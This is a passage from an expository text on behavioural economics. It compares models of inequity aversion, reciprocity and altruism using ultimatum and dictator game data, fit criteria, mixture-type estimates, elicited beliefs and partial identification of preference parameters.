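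The study concludes that spite, meaning a positive alpha, drives refusals. But the model has no term for reciprocity, so a responder who punishes stingy proposers will also appear to have a positive alpha.

### Which models the tests separate

| Pair of models | Most informative comparison | Separated? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion and concern for welfare, when behind | Paying 25 to raise a richer person from 400 to 750 | Yes |
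| Inequity aversion and concern for welfare, when ahead | Giving at different prices, up to equal payoffs | No |
| Fehr-Schmidt and ERC | Equalising two other people's payoffs while one's own share stays fixed | Yes |
| Inequity aversion and competitiveness | (400, 600) or (600, 600) | Yes |
| Inequity aversion and retaliation | (800, 200) or (0, 0), with and without an earlier selfish move | Partly, because refusals were rare |
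| Dislike of being behind and moral concern | Refusals in the ultimatum game | No, without dictator choices as well |

A "yes" means that the models predict different choices, but different people may still follow different models. When half of the deciders pay to help a richer person, and a third of another group refuse a richer person a gain that costs the decider nothing, each model probably describes some of the people.

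None of these experiments separates punishing an unkind act from disliking an unkind person, the motive in Levine's model, because a selfish move is both an unkind act and evidence of an unkind person. To separate the two, subjects would need evidence of the other player's character besides the move they are responding to, such as that player's choices in an earlier game with someone else.

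## Estimated parameters, types of people and predictive success

Some people may dislike having less than someone else, and others may pay to help someone richer. Researchers estimate how common and how strong each preference is by fitting utility functions to choices and comparing the fits. A false model can also fit well if it is flexible enough or if the choices in the games are easy to predict.

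### Likelihood and penalties

The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigned to the choices people made. It is negative, and values closer to zero indicate a better fit. For Charness and Rabin's 903 decisions, assigning 50% to each option every time gives a log-likelihood of −625.9. The typical probability of the observed choice is 52% under their selfish model and 56% under their model with reciprocity, so even the better model predicts individual decisions poorly.

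An extra parameter can never reduce the best attainable likelihood, so a fair comparison has to charge for it. Two common criteria are

AIC = 2 × k − 2 × log-likelihood,

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × log-likelihood,

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of observations and lower scores are better. Here is how they rank Charness and Rabin's models, counting the precision parameter lambda in k:

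| Model | k | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 1 | −593.4 | 1188.8 | 1193.6 |
| Concern for poorer people only | 2 | −527.9 | 1059.8 | 1069.4 |
| Distributional | 3 | −527.7 | 1061.4 | 1075.8 |
| With reciprocity | 4 | −523.1 | 1054.2 | 1073.4 |

The model with reciprocity has the better AIC. The model with only concern for poorer people has the better BIC, which applies a penalty of 6.8 points per parameter here, compared with 2 for AIC. Both calculations treat the 903 decisions as independent, although the same people made several of them.

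Penalties of this kind cannot separate observationally equivalent models. For example, a model of envy and a model of retaliation, each with one parameter, fit refusals of low offers equally well, so they score the same on both criteria however large the sample.

### Predicting new choices

A harder test is to fit a model to some choices and predict others. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) reports such a test with 1,731 people in Switzerland who divided money between themselves and a stranger. It compares utility models with boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The trees reproduced 96.8% to 99.9% of the choices used to train them, but predicted only 27.9% to 33.0% of choices in new situations. A utility model with three types of people predicted 66.5% to 72.5%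 of the new choices. A model with separate parameters for every person did no better, at 67.9% to 70.4%.

The trees were fitted to what people chose from particular menus, while the utility models estimated how people trade off their own payoff against someone else's, which carries over to new menus. This is good evidence that stable trade-offs exist, but not for any one motive, because the two-parameter utility function allowed for envy, altruism, inequity aversion and selfishness.

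Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors have proposed two measures that put a good fit in proportion. The first is completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − smallest achievable error).

In Charness and Rabin's six two-person dictator games, with 232 decisions, predicting 50% everywhere gives a log-likelihood of −161. A model that treats everyone alike can at best predict the observed share in each game, which gives −124. The fitted model with reciprocity gives about −135, so its completeness is about 0.7. Its largest error is in the choice between (300, 600) and (700, 500), where it predicts that 62% take the second option, but only 33% did.

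The second measure, restrictiveness, is how badly a model fits artificial data generated at random. If a model fits almost any pattern, its fit to the real data is little evidence for it. For example, a freely chosen mix of Fehr-Schmidt types can fit any refusal rates that fall steadily as offers out of a fixed total rise towards half, so its restrictiveness for such data is zero.

Prediction contests also guard against flexibility, because entrants commit to their models before they see the data. Eyal Ert, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth organised one in 2010 for simple two-person games in which one player moves first. They drew the games at random and asked for computer programs to predict choices from payoffs. The best of the baseline models they fitted beforehand assumed that people choose by one of several rules, such as maximising their own payoff or the joint payoff, and that the probability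 of using each rule stays the same across games. Such a model can predict group behaviour well without assuming that any individual has a stable utility function.

### The dispute over the calibration

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) fitted a distribution of alphas and betas to data from ultimatum games, then tested it on two market games and two public goods games. Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, objected that ultimatum games cannot identify the joint distribution of alpha and beta. Refusals reveal only a responder's alpha and offers reveal only a proposer's beta, so unless the same people play both roles, the data don't show how alpha and beta are related. The prediction for public goods games with punishment depends on that relationship.

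The data also leave wide intervals for each parameter. A proposer who offers half must have a beta of at least 0.5, but it could be much higher than the 0.6 that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for 40% of people. Shaked showed that this choice mattered in a market game where one proposer makes an offer to five competing responders. For the proposer to end up with nearly everything, the model requires two things:

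1. At least one responder must be selfish. With 30% of people selfish, the chance of this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.
2. The proposer's beta must be below 5/6. Each dollar given to a responder costs the proposer $1 and reduces the inequality penalty by 6/5 × beta, so above 5/6 the proposer prefers to share.

When the highest beta is 0.6, every proposer meets the second condition and the prediction is 83%, close to the roughly 80% observed in the experiment. Raising the highest beta to 0.84 makes 40% of proposers fail that condition and lowers the prediction to 50%.

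It is hard to believe that so many people have a beta of 0.84, since they would then pay up to $5.25 to raise a poorer person's payoff by $1. But that judgement isn't based on ultimatum game data, so it doesn't support the claim that ultimatum data alone predicted the result. Shaked also complained that Fehr and Schmidt had called their test "crude" in 1999 and later described its predictions as quantitatively accurate.

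Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used Fehr and Schmidt's work as a case study to argue that the field should tighten its standards. They charged, among other things, that Fehr and Schmidt had changed the parameters to suit new data. Three later papers on employment and other contracts had replaced the original four types with two, with 60% of people selfish and 40% having an alpha of 2 and a beta of 0.6.

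Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to have found the only mix of types consistent with ultimatum games. They had used two types in the contract papers because four made the mathematics very tedious, and kept the same two throughout. They also argued that a theory can be useful without describing everyone. In one contract experiment, the two-type model predicted an average effort of 5.4, and the observed average was 5.2. The model also predicted an average bonus of 6.2, but employers paid an average of 10.4. They added that these experiments were not designed to test inequity aversion and were not evidence that the motive exists.

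Fehr and Schmidt also criticized the alternative that Binmore and Shaked preferred, in which the framing of an experiment triggers some social norm. They said this can explain any outcome unless a theory specifies which norm applies when. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, sided with them and called Binmore and Shaked's critique deeply flawed. In a rejoinder, also titled *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked answered that neither reply had challenged their facts, and they accepted that social preferences and norms are real.

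On identification, Fehr and Schmidt were closer to their critics than the tone of the debate suggests, since they conceded that many mixes of types fit the ultimatum data. One mix's success in other games is informative only if it would have been hard to achieve. It was easy in the market game where several proposers compete for one responder, because selfishness and inequity aversion with any mix of types both predict that the responder gets everything.

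### The same people in several games

A model can also predict the right distribution of choices but be wrong about who makes them. Suppose it implies that people cooperate in two games under the same condition on beta, and 40% cooperate in each. If the model is right and people make no mistakes, the same 40% cooperate in both games. If the choices are unrelated, only 16% cooperate in both. The cooperation rate in each game is 40% either way, so comparing the rates cannot distinguish these cases.

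In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2006), Blanco, Engelmann and Normann had the same people play an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and a public goods game. They kept 61 of the 72 participants, dropping those whose answers implied no single value of alpha or beta. Each person's lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game gave their alpha. For beta, dictators chose between keeping 20 while the other player got nothing and a series of equal divisions from (0, 0) to (20, 20). Someone who is indifferent between keeping the 20 and (11, 11), which was roughly the average switching point, has a beta of 1 − 11/20 = 0.45.

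These values imply predictions about behaviour in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a second mover whose partner has cooperated chooses between (14, 14) and (7, 17), and should cooperate if beta is above 0.3. Blanco and colleagues found that the model had considerable predictive power for the group as a whole but often failed to predict what individuals did. Several correlations implied by the model did not appear, and a person's alpha and beta explained very little of what they did in the other games.

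Measurement error could explain some of this failure, since each parameter was estimated from a single switching point in a game played once. Retaliation could also contribute, since an alpha estimated from refusals may partly reflect anger at stingy offers. Under either explanation, two short games still don't reliably predict what a particular person will do in a third.

### Pooled estimates

Researchers have estimated alpha and beta for many groups of people. In *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles, and five months later they extended the analysis to 289 estimates from 40 articles.

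| Version | Mean alpha (envy) | Mean beta (guilt) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 0.426 [0.240, 0.620] | 0.290 [0.212, 0.366] |
| December 2022 | 0.467 [0.302, 0.642] | 0.331 [0.266, 0.396] |

The pooled beta is close to the average of 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 mix of types, and the pooled alpha is about half their average of 0.85. The later version corrects for possible publication bias, which lowers the pooled alpha to 0.34 and raises the pooled beta to about 0.40.

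The intervals describe uncertainty about the mean and are a poor guide to what a new study will estimate. Almost none of the variation between estimates of alpha comes from sampling error. About 58% is between studies and 42% is between estimates within the same study. Nearly 40% of the estimates are zero or negative, and the median is only 0.12.

The task explains part of this spread, as Fehr and Charness's figures from the same meta-analysis also suggested. In the December version, the mean alpha is 0.24 when people only choose between divisions of money and 0.83 when they play games in which others also make choices. Beta is lower in games, at 0.23 compared with 0.37. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret the higher alpha in games as a mixture of concern for equity and reciprocity. If so, no single alpha suits every new setting, and more studies of the same kind would only narrow the interval around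 an average of estimates that measure different things.

Averaging can also hide differences between people. One study in the meta-analysis found three types, with alphas of −0.159, −0.065 and 0.437. Their average, weighted by each type's share, is −0.042, which implies almost selfish behavior and describes none of the three types.

### Sorting people into types

That study is *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* by Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018). They asked students in Zurich to make 117 choices, each between two payoff pairs, and 174 of the students repeated the task three months later. In 39 of the choices, nobody had made an earlier move. These choices varied the cost of changing the other person's payoff, both when the decider was ahead and when the decider was behind, so they identify rho and sigma.

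The other 78 choices offered the same options, but after a move by the other player. In one, the other player acted kindly by passing up (530, 550) and letting the decider choose between (270, 1050) and (390, 690). In another, the other player acted unkindly by passing up (880, 590) and leaving the decider with (1020, 450) or (720, 210). As in Charness and Rabin's games, comparing choices with and without the earlier move isolates reciprocity.

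Bruhin and colleagues then fitted a finite mixture model. It assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own parameters, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. For each person, the likelihood is

share of type 1 × L1 + share of type 2 × L2 + ...,

where L1 is the probability of all that person's choices under the parameters of type 1, calculated with the logit choice rule, and so on. Maximising the product of these likelihoods over everyone yields the parameters and shares together. The probability that a person belongs to type 1 is then the first term divided by the whole sum.

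These probabilities quickly approach 0 or 1 as the number of decisions grows. Suppose two types are equally common, and one pays to help 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone who helps in seven of ten decisions belongs to the first type with 99.6% probability. With 117 decisions, near-certain assignments are unsurprising. They mean that one type fits a person much better than the others do, but even that type may not fit closely.

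The researcher still has to choose the number of types. Bruhin and colleagues point out that using AIC tends to give too many types in mixture models and that BIC has performed poorly in simulations. They used a criterion that divides the ambiguity of the assignments by the gain in log-likelihood over a model with one type, and chose three types on that basis. With two types, the minority who dislike being behind were merged into the other types. With four, the largest type split in two and the estimates changed significantly between sessions.

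| Type | Share | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | Pays 86 cents to give the other $1 | Pays 19 cents to give the other $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | Pays 15 cents to give the other $1 | Pays 7 cents to give the other $1 |
| Behindness-averse | about 10% | No significant concern | Pays 30 cents to cost the other $1 |

The last figure differs from the study's 78 cents. With a sigma of −0.437, the weight on one's own payoff is 1.437, so the most a person would pay to reduce the other person's payoff by $1 is 0.437/1.437, or 30 cents.

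No selfish type appeared, although simulations suggested that the method would have found one. Earlier studies that assumed a selfish type often classified around half of their participants as selfish. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that many of these people were moderate altruists, who look selfish unless helping is very cheap. Reciprocity mattered less than distributional preferences for all three types. It was strongest among the strong altruists. When ahead, they would pay $1.59 instead of 86 cents if the other person had been kind.

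After excluding 14 people with very inconsistent choices, Bruhin and colleagues found that 76% of the rest fell into the same type in both sessions. Randomly reassigning people in the same proportions would have put about 42% in the same type. The behindness-averse type was the least stable, as only 56.5% of its members in the second session had belonged to it in the first.

The students also played new games in the second session. In ten trust games, the first mover could settle for 600 each or trust the second mover, who then chose between keeping 1,200 and paying a cost to give the first mover 900. Personality, cognitive ability and demographic measures explained 5.9% of the variation in who repaid trust. Adding predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%, and adding individual estimates raised it only to 37.4%. In two games with rewards and punishments, the figures were 3.5%,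 26.7% and 30.2%. The types' twelve preference parameters predicted almost as well as the 640 individual ones. This is more encouraging than the result from Blanco and colleagues, perhaps because 117 decisions measure a person's preferences much better than two switching points.

The estimates systematically underpredicted reciprocity. They implied that behindness-averse people would never repay trust, but at low and moderate costs these people did so about as often as the moderate altruists. Both altruistic types also punished unkind moves, which their parameters ruled out. Bruhin and colleagues think this happened because kindness and unkindness were more obvious in the new games. The estimated weights on payoffs transferred to the new games better than the estimated strength of reciprocity, and a model like Charness and Rabin's requires both.

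### Students and the general population

Nobody in Bruhin and colleagues' sample belonged to a type that dislikes both being ahead and being behind. They suggested that this could be because all the participants were students or because none of the choices without an earlier move offered an equal division.

*The Missing Type* (Epper, Senn and Fehr, 2024) compared 65 students in Zurich with 815 people who were representative of the Swiss population in age, gender and region. Participants made 12 choices, each among seven ways to divide money with another person, including an equal split. In some choices they could pay to raise the other person's payoff, and in others they could pay to lower it. An algorithm grouped people by their raw choices, without assuming a utility function or a number of groups.

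| Group | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse | 50.8% | none |
| Altruistic | 34.4% | 45.5% |
| Predominantly selfish | 14.8% | 54.5% |

The inequality-averse group mostly chose equal payoffs, whether by giving money to someone poorer or by destroying the money of someone richer. Nobody had provoked them, so retaliation cannot explain the destruction. Spite is also a poor explanation, because a spiteful person would not pay to help someone poorer. These choices are better evidence for inequity aversion than refusals in the ultimatum game are. However, the group may just be following a rule of choosing equal shares whenever possible, rather than disliking larger gaps more than smaller ones.

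Only one of the 65 students usually chose equality in both kinds of decision. Based on the population shares, Epper and colleagues would have expected 20 to 30. Even in a sample this small, sampling error could hardly produce a difference that large. Older people disliked inequality more, both when they were ahead and when they were behind. Among young people, those with more education showed less concern for others. Income made no apparent difference.

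The meta-analysis reached different results from Epper and colleagues. Its December version found no difference in alpha or beta between students and other people, and its July version found that other adults minded being behind less than students did. But only about a quarter of the studies included non-students, and the studies used different tasks, which could have masked differences between people. Epper and colleagues gave both groups the same task, which makes their comparison more convincing for Switzerland.

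Fehr and colleagues found the same three groups in each of their four Swiss data sets, with 45% to 53% of people in the inequality-averse group.

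## Separating preferences from beliefs

When people choose between fixed divisions of money, they know what each option will pay. A proposer in the ultimatum game does not, because the responder may refuse the offer. A proposer who offers half may want an equal division or may be afraid of ending up with nothing.

Suppose two proposers each have $10 to divide. One is inequity-averse, with alpha = 1 and beta = 0.6, and is certain that the responder will accept any offer. This proposer is in the same position as a dictator and, with a beta above 0.5, offers $5. The other proposer cares only about money but believes that an offer of m dollars has an m/10 chance of acceptance. This proposer's expected earnings are

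(10 − m) × m/10,

which come to $2.40 for an offer of $4, $2.50 for $5 and $2.40 for $6. Both proposers choose (5, 5). They would also both offer half of $100 if the selfish proposer's belief depends only on the share offered, so raising the stakes would not separate them.

A dictator game would distinguish the two proposers, since the selfish one would keep everything and the other would still give $5. But this comparison assumes that people have the same preferences in both games, and pooled estimates of alpha and beta differ between games and simple choices.

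### Manski's argument

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that researchers cannot recover proposers' preferences from their offers alone. In his example, proposers are either selfish or fair-minded, and a fair-minded proposer maximises the expected product of the two payoffs. Each proposer also holds one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $10 to divide, they make these offers:

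| Believed chance of acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at half | $2.50 | $5 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at half | $5 | $5 |
| 0% for an offer of nothing, rising to 100% at the full $10 | $5 | $6.67 |

Four of the six types of proposer offer half ($5), and only some of those four are fair-minded. If 70% of proposers offered $5, 20% offered $2.50 and 10% offered $6.67, the share of fair-minded proposers could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 80%. More offers of the same kind would not narrow that range.

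The same problem affects any game where one person moves first and another responds, including the investment game. In models of kindness, responders' beliefs about what proposers expected are also unknown.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Economists usually deal with this problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The conclusions can be very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose responders have the distribution of alphas that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 and make no mistakes. Then 90% accept $4 and everyone accepts $5. A selfish proposer who knows this expects $5.40 from offering $4 and $5 from offering $5, so they offer $4. A researcher who assumes correct beliefs would conclude that anyone who offers $5 has a beta above 0.22. But a selfish proposer who thinks that only 80% of responders accept $4 expects $4.80 from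 that offer, so they offer $5, and the researcher wrongly concludes that they care about fairness.

To avoid such mistakes, proposers would need to know how many responders refuse each offer, which depends on how common each alpha is. Castillo and Cross (2004), in *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments*, object that the assumption credits subjects with knowledge that researchers run these experiments partly to obtain. They show that experiments can still put informative bounds on the distribution of types without the assumption.

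Manski adds that people, like economists, must form their expectations by inference from limited data. Experimental subjects often have almost none. *Social preferences or moral concerns* does not require beliefs to be correct, on the grounds that people who play an anonymous game once can hardly form accurate ones.

Beliefs may also be related to preferences. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2014) studied a social dilemma in which one player moved first, and found that people's beliefs about second movers were biased towards what they themselves did in that role. Most people chose the best first move given their stated beliefs, so someone who cooperates as a first mover may do so partly because they expect others to resemble them. These beliefs were the main reason why people behaved similarly in the two roles, but not the only one, because first movers' own choices as second movers still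 helped to predict what they did when they knew the true probability of cooperation.

### Asking proposers what they expect

Researchers can also measure beliefs directly. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, did this with a representative Dutch internet panel. They analysed 377 proposers and 335 responders in an ultimatum game over €10, and a separate group of 260 dictators. Proposers chose from eight offers, none of them an equal split, and responders decided in advance whether to accept each one. After choosing an offer, proposers estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each of the eight, or how many would reject it.

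| Offer | Proposers who made it | Responders who accepted it | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 0.5% | 5% | €0.53 |
| €1.50 | 0.5% | 16% | €1.32 |
| €3 | 4% | 32% | €2.22 |
| €4.50 | 39% | 93% | €5.13 |
| €5.50 | 53% | 92% | €4.12 |
| €7 | 1% | 68% | €2.05 |
| €8.50 | 0% | 58% | €0.87 |
| €10 | 1% | 55% | €0 |

If proposers had known the true acceptance rates, fear of refusal could explain nearly 40% of the offers, because a selfish proposer would have offered €4.50. But their beliefs differed substantially from those rates. The estimates imply that a typical proposer put the chance of acceptance at about 42% for €3 and 54% for €4.50. With those beliefs, the two offers have almost the same expected earnings, about €3, so a selfish proposer has little reason to prefer the larger one.

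Bellemare and colleagues fitted a model of inequity aversion in which the penalty for a payoff gap need not be proportional to its size. They multiplied the utility of each offer by the probability that the proposer thought it would be accepted, and allowed for a link between beliefs and preferences. For comparison, they fitted a second model in which every proposer had correct beliefs. They then used both models to predict the dictators' choices, which they had not used to fit either model.

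| Dictators who gave | Actual | Predicted with stated beliefs | Predicted with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| €4.50 | 51% | 44% | Almost none |

The model that assumed correct beliefs probably failed because it attributed too many of the ultimatum offers to fear of refusal, which made proposers look much more selfish than they were. The assumption about beliefs also changed the estimated shape of their preferences. When the model used stated beliefs instead, it estimated that each additional euro by which proposers were behind hurt them less than the one before, an effect absent under correct beliefs.

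Separating beliefs from preferences also shows that different groups can make similar offers for different reasons. In simulations for men without jobs, most proposers in every group offered close to half. Young and highly educated men did so mainly because they expected responders to reject lower offers, while older and less educated men did so because they disliked inequality. Beliefs did not vary significantly with age or education, so the difference came from preferences.

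Stated beliefs can depend on how the question is worded. Proposers predicted less acceptance when asked about acceptance than when asked about rejection. Bellemare and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that the two wordings distort beliefs by equal amounts in opposite directions. They did not pay for accurate answers, although they cite studies in which paying made no significant difference. Payment can also distort behaviour if proposers predict only the response to their own offer, because they may then choose an offer whose response is easy to predict. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) points out that asking about every possible offer avoids this.

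Measuring beliefs does not settle which model of fairness is right. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that ERC and other models might fit their data equally well. The responders' choices also pose a problem for the standard form of inequity aversion. About 43% of responders accepted offers near half but refused some that were much more generous. And 45% refused (0, 10), which in that model requires a beta above 1, outside Fehr and Schmidt's limits. Some of them may have been following a norm against taking too much, rather than weighing inequality against money.

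### Weaker assumptions about preferences and beliefs

Castillo, Cross and Freer (2019), in *Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, asked how much researchers can learn without assuming a particular utility function or correct beliefs. Their main assumption is that preferences are quasi-monotone, meaning that the decider likes a new division at least as much as the old one if neither person loses and the decider gains at least as much as the other person.

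Under quasi-monotonicity, a responder who accepts (8, 2) must also accept (9, 3), and one who refuses (8, 2) must refuse (7, 1). Nobody should refuse half or more of the money, because moving from (0, 0) to such an offer benefits the responder at least as much as the proposer. The assumption does not determine whether a responder accepts (8, 2). Anyone whose welfare weights are no greater than 1 satisfies it, including altruistic, envious and competitive people, so evidence for quasi-monotonicity does not favour any one of these motives.

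Castillo and colleagues also assume that proposers expect responders to have such preferences. If every responder would prefer one offer to another, proposers must think the preferred offer is at least as likely to be accepted. A proposer who can raise both payoffs by $1 would prefer the new division and think it at least as likely to be accepted, so it is a better offer whatever their exact beliefs. This is enough to apply the consistency check that Andreoni and Miller used for dictators.

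To test these assumptions, Castillo and colleagues had 83 Georgetown University students play nine ultimatum games in both roles. The games varied the amount of money and the price of giving, which ranged from 20 cents to $5 for each dollar the responder received.

| Test | Consistent | Consistent with small exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 83% | 94%, allowing negligible violations |
| Responses | 65% | 90%, allowing up to 5 violations in 117 decisions |
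| Stated beliefs about refusals | 81% | not reported |

The result for offers is not trivial, since about 90% of proposers choosing at random would have failed. The result for responses is less impressive, because 31 of the 54 fully consistent responders accepted every offer and so could not violate the assumption. Of the 52 responders who refused at least one offer, only 23 (44%) were fully consistent. In a replication with 40 students in Texas, 95% of proposers were consistent apart from negligible violations, and 78% of responders had at most five violations.

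If a proposer passes the test, some combination of preferences and beliefs can explain their offers, but the test does not identify which one. Both proposers in the example at the start of this section, who each offered $5, could pass. Responders' choices are more informative about preferences because responders know what they will get if they accept or reject an offer.

The Dutch data suggest that even these weak assumptions do not hold everywhere. A large minority of Dutch responders refused offers of more than half, and proposers anticipated this, giving lower estimates of acceptance for offers above half. Quasi-monotonicity therefore seems a reasonable approximation for American students but a poor one for the Dutch population.

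### Ratings instead of choices

Another approach is to ask people to rate outcomes, which requires neither choices nor beliefs about other people's behaviour. In *Estimating Social Preferences Using Stated Satisfaction*, Diaz, Houser and colleagues (2021) asked 106 students at George Mason University to rate from 1 to 7 how satisfied they would be with each of 21 divisions of money. In every division, the student received $20 and another person received between $10 and $30. A random draw determined which division the experimenters paid out, so the ratings could not affect anyone's earnings. The other person had done nothing to the student, so the student had no reason to retaliate.

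On average, satisfaction was highest when both people received $20. It fell by 0.20 standardised units for each dollar the student was behind and by 0.06 for each dollar ahead. Of the 106 students, 80 gave equality their highest rating, and 69 of those 80 minded being behind at least as much as being ahead. Most of the other 26 became less satisfied as the other person's payment rose, even when that person was poorer. The ratings were fairly stable. When Diaz and colleagues later paid students to reproduce their answers, more than 60% of the new ratings were within half a point of the originals.

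This is good evidence that many people feel worse about unequal payments even when nobody is to blame. However, the slopes are not the alpha and beta used in models of choice. Alpha measures how much of their own money a person would give up to reduce a gap, but the students' own payment never changed within the list. A slope of 0.20 would correspond to an alpha of 0.5 if an extra dollar for both people raised satisfaction by 0.4, but to an alpha of 2 if it raised satisfaction by 0.1. A slope below 1 therefore does not show that beta is below 1.

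The same students also played an ultimatum game and a modified dictator game, and the estimates of alpha and beta from their choices were larger than those from their ratings. Diaz and colleagues suggest that the games also capture reciprocity, but the difference in units makes the sizes of the estimates hard to compare.

The order of the two parameters is easier to compare. In the ratings, beta was larger than alpha for 14% of the students whose satisfaction peaked at equality, compared with 38% of people in the four-game experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. Retaliation cannot explain this difference, because it would increase the alpha estimated from refusals, so beta would exceed alpha less often in games. Social pressure to give could explain it, because it would increase the beta estimated from dictator choices.

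Satisfaction ratings and choices may also measure different things. A person can be unhappy about having less than someone else and still think it wrong to hold that person back. Diaz and colleagues cite earlier research finding that well-being matters to people's choices but is not all they try to maximise. It is also unclear what people mean by their ratings. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2023) asked survey respondents what they meant by their answers to common questions about happiness and life satisfaction. The responses differed from what researchers assume, and varied between questions and social groups. Ratings of small payments may be easier to interpret, but a list in which only the other person's payment changes could encourage people to compare payments.

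Charness and Rabin's experiments suggest that choices and ratings may diverge. In one of their games, 69% of deciders made another person richer than themselves at no cost. Only three of the 106 students who rated divisions gave higher satisfaction ratings throughout the list as the other person's payment rose. However, the deciders and the students were different people facing different amounts, and some deciders may have been indifferent. A better test would ask the same people to rate (20, 20) and (30, 20) and then choose between them. If many rated the equal division higher but chose to give the other person $30, satisfaction would be a poor measure of the utility behind their choices.

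## Sets of fairness parameters consistent with the data

When several utility functions fit the observed choices, a researcher can add assumptions until only one fits, or report them all. Econometricians call the second approach partial identification. The identified set, which Molinari (2020) calls the sharp identification region in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, contains every parameter value that could have generated the observed distribution of choices under the researcher's assumptions. The analysis starts from the data alone and adds assumptions step by step, so readers can see how much each one contributes. Molinari cites Koopmans and Reiersøl's 1950 warning against choosing assumptions because they make a parameter identifiable.

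### One respondent, one inequality at a time

Suppose a respondent has the preferences in Charness and Rabin's model and always chooses the option they prefer. At first, sigma, the weight they put on a richer person's payoff, could have any value.

The respondent chooses (800, 200) over (0, 0) when nobody has made an offer. The first option is worth 800 × sigma + 200 × (1 − sigma) = 200 + 600 × sigma and the second is worth 0, so sigma is at least −1/3. The respondent then chooses (400, 400) over (750, 375). The first option is worth 400 and the second is worth 375 + 375 × sigma, so sigma is at most 1/15.

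The identified set for sigma therefore runs from −1/3 to 1/15. It includes −0.2, which describes an envious person, 0, which describes a selfish person, and 0.05, which describes a person who cares a little about the welfare of richer people. All three would make the same two choices every time, so repeating the questions would not distinguish between them.

The set still predicts some new choices. No one with parameters in the set would give up (400, 400) for (750, 350), because that requires a sigma of at least 1/8. But some would give it up for (750, 390) and others would not, because that requires a sigma above 1/36. A new question narrows the set only if different parameters in it predict different answers.

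A choice between (750, 400) and (400, 400) splits the set at zero, since the options differ in utility by 350 × sigma. A respondent who chooses (750, 400) has a sigma between 0 and 1/15, and one who chooses (400, 400) has a sigma between −1/3 and 0. A selfish person is indifferent and could choose either. Inferring the sign of sigma also depends less on the model than the limits of −1/3 and 1/15, which assume linear utility. Anyone who chooses (750, 400) weakly prefers the richer person's gain, whatever the shape of their utility function.

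Real respondents make mistakes. Under the logit choice rule, any choice is possible at any value of sigma, so a single choice can't rule any out. But the rule implies that people choose the better option more than half the time, so the same inequalities hold if they are applied to the option a respondent chooses most often over many repetitions.

Exact frequencies can narrow the set further. Suppose the respondent takes (800, 200) 98% of the time and keeps (400, 400) over (750, 375) 70% of the time. If the precision parameter lambda is the same in both choices, the log odds give two equations:

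lambda × (200 + 600 × sigma) = 3.89,

lambda × (25 − 375 × sigma) = 0.85.

The only solution has a sigma of −0.037, so the interval has shrunk to a single point. Most of this precision comes from the assumption about lambda. If the respondent is actually twice as precise in the second choice, sigma is 0.007, and the researcher has wrongly classified a slightly benevolent person as slightly envious.

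### Adding a refused ultimatum

Now suppose that the respondent, again making no mistakes, refuses $2 out of $10 in an ultimatum game, and that such an offer counts as misbehaviour. Theta, the drop in the respondent's weight on the proposer's payoff, must then satisfy

theta ≥ 1/3 + sigma.

The identified set is now a region in two dimensions. Theta must be at least 0 when sigma is −1/3 and at least 0.4 when sigma is 1/15, and it has no upper limit. If the respondent also accepts an offer of $3, then theta cannot exceed 3/4 + sigma, and the region becomes a parallelogram:

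| Sigma | Lowest theta | Highest theta |
|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1/15 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

Reporting only the range of each parameter, −1/3 to 1/15 for sigma and 0 to 0.82 for theta, would lose information. A sigma of 1/15 and a theta of 0.1 both lie within those ranges, but someone with that combination would accept the $2. Molinari uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains the identified set and possibly other values. Outer regions are often easier to compute and sometimes precise enough for the question.

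A choice can also help restrict a parameter that does not affect it. If the respondent chooses (750, 400) over (400, 400), sigma cannot be negative, so theta must be at least 1/3. This choice involves no retaliation, but it rules out envy as the reason for the refused offer. None of these choices restricts rho, the weight on a poorer person's payoff.

### From one person to a population

When Charness and Rabin offered these choices to different groups without an earlier move, everyone chose (800, 200) over (0, 0), 49% chose (750, 375) over (400, 400), and 69% chose (750, 400) over (400, 400). Suppose these shares hold exactly in a single population whose members make no mistakes, and that nobody's sigma exceeds 1/2, a limit Charness and Rabin consider natural.

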